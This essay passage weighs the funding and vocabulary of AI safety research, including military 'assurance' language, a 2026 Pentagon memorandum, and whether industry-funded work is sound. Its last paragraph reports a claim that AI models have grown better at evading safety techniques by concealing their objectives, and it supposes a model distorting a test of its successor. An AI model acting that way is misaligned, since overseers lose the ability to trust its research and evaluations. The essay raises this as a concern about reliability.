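Some researchers have explained why they preferred less dramatic language. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of research questions. They argued that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and they avoided such scenarios mainly because these can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for cleaning. Ten years later Amodei's company was warning investors about existential risk, so using milder language evidently didn't mean having no larger fear.

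The words "assurance" and "robustness" are too old for anyone to have invented them as substitutes. The Pentagon's standards for secure computers used "assurance" in the 1980s, and since at least the 1960s statisticians have called a method "robust" if it still works when some of the data are bad. DARPA's request for "high assurance" in its CLARA programme is ordinary engineering language. An applicant could still choose an old word because it sounds dull, but the grant text wouldn't show that motive.

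The names of civilian programmes are also evidence against a general effort to hide the subject. The National Science Foundation put "Safe" in a programme title in 2023, and Britain's research agency used "Safeguarded". British ministers later replaced "safety" with "security", but they did not mention films when explaining why.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum that gave American researchers a political reason to choose their words carefully. Its section on "Responsible AI" is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A researcher who wants Pentagon money would be sensible to write "assurance" instead of "responsible AI", even if the experiments stay the same. Comparing one team's proposals from before and after the memorandum would show whether this is happening.

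### Good motives and sound research

Judging a funder's motives takes different evidence from judging whether the research it paid for is sound. Money that a company gave up is some evidence of its motives. Judging the research requires asking whether the method could have produced a result the funder disliked, whether other people can repeat the work, and whether the funder could have stopped its publication.

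Ronald Arkin seems to have sincerely wanted robots to kill fewer civilians, but the "ethical governor" he designed could still approve an attack on the wrong people. The alarm about Japan that helped win support for Strategic Computing was exaggerated, but some of the program's research was useful.

Motives affect which questions get money. Tobacco companies funded some competent medical research, which suited them partly because it wasn't about cigarettes. The Alignment Project takes money from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so it matters whether it would fund a study that might show one of their current products is unsafe to sell. We can't find that out by checking the methods of the studies it does fund.

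Research done with good motives can also be unreliable. In the prospectus, Anthropic says that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine the work. According to Nolan, it also says that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. If a model distorted a test of its successor, the result would be wrong even if the company wanted an accurate one.
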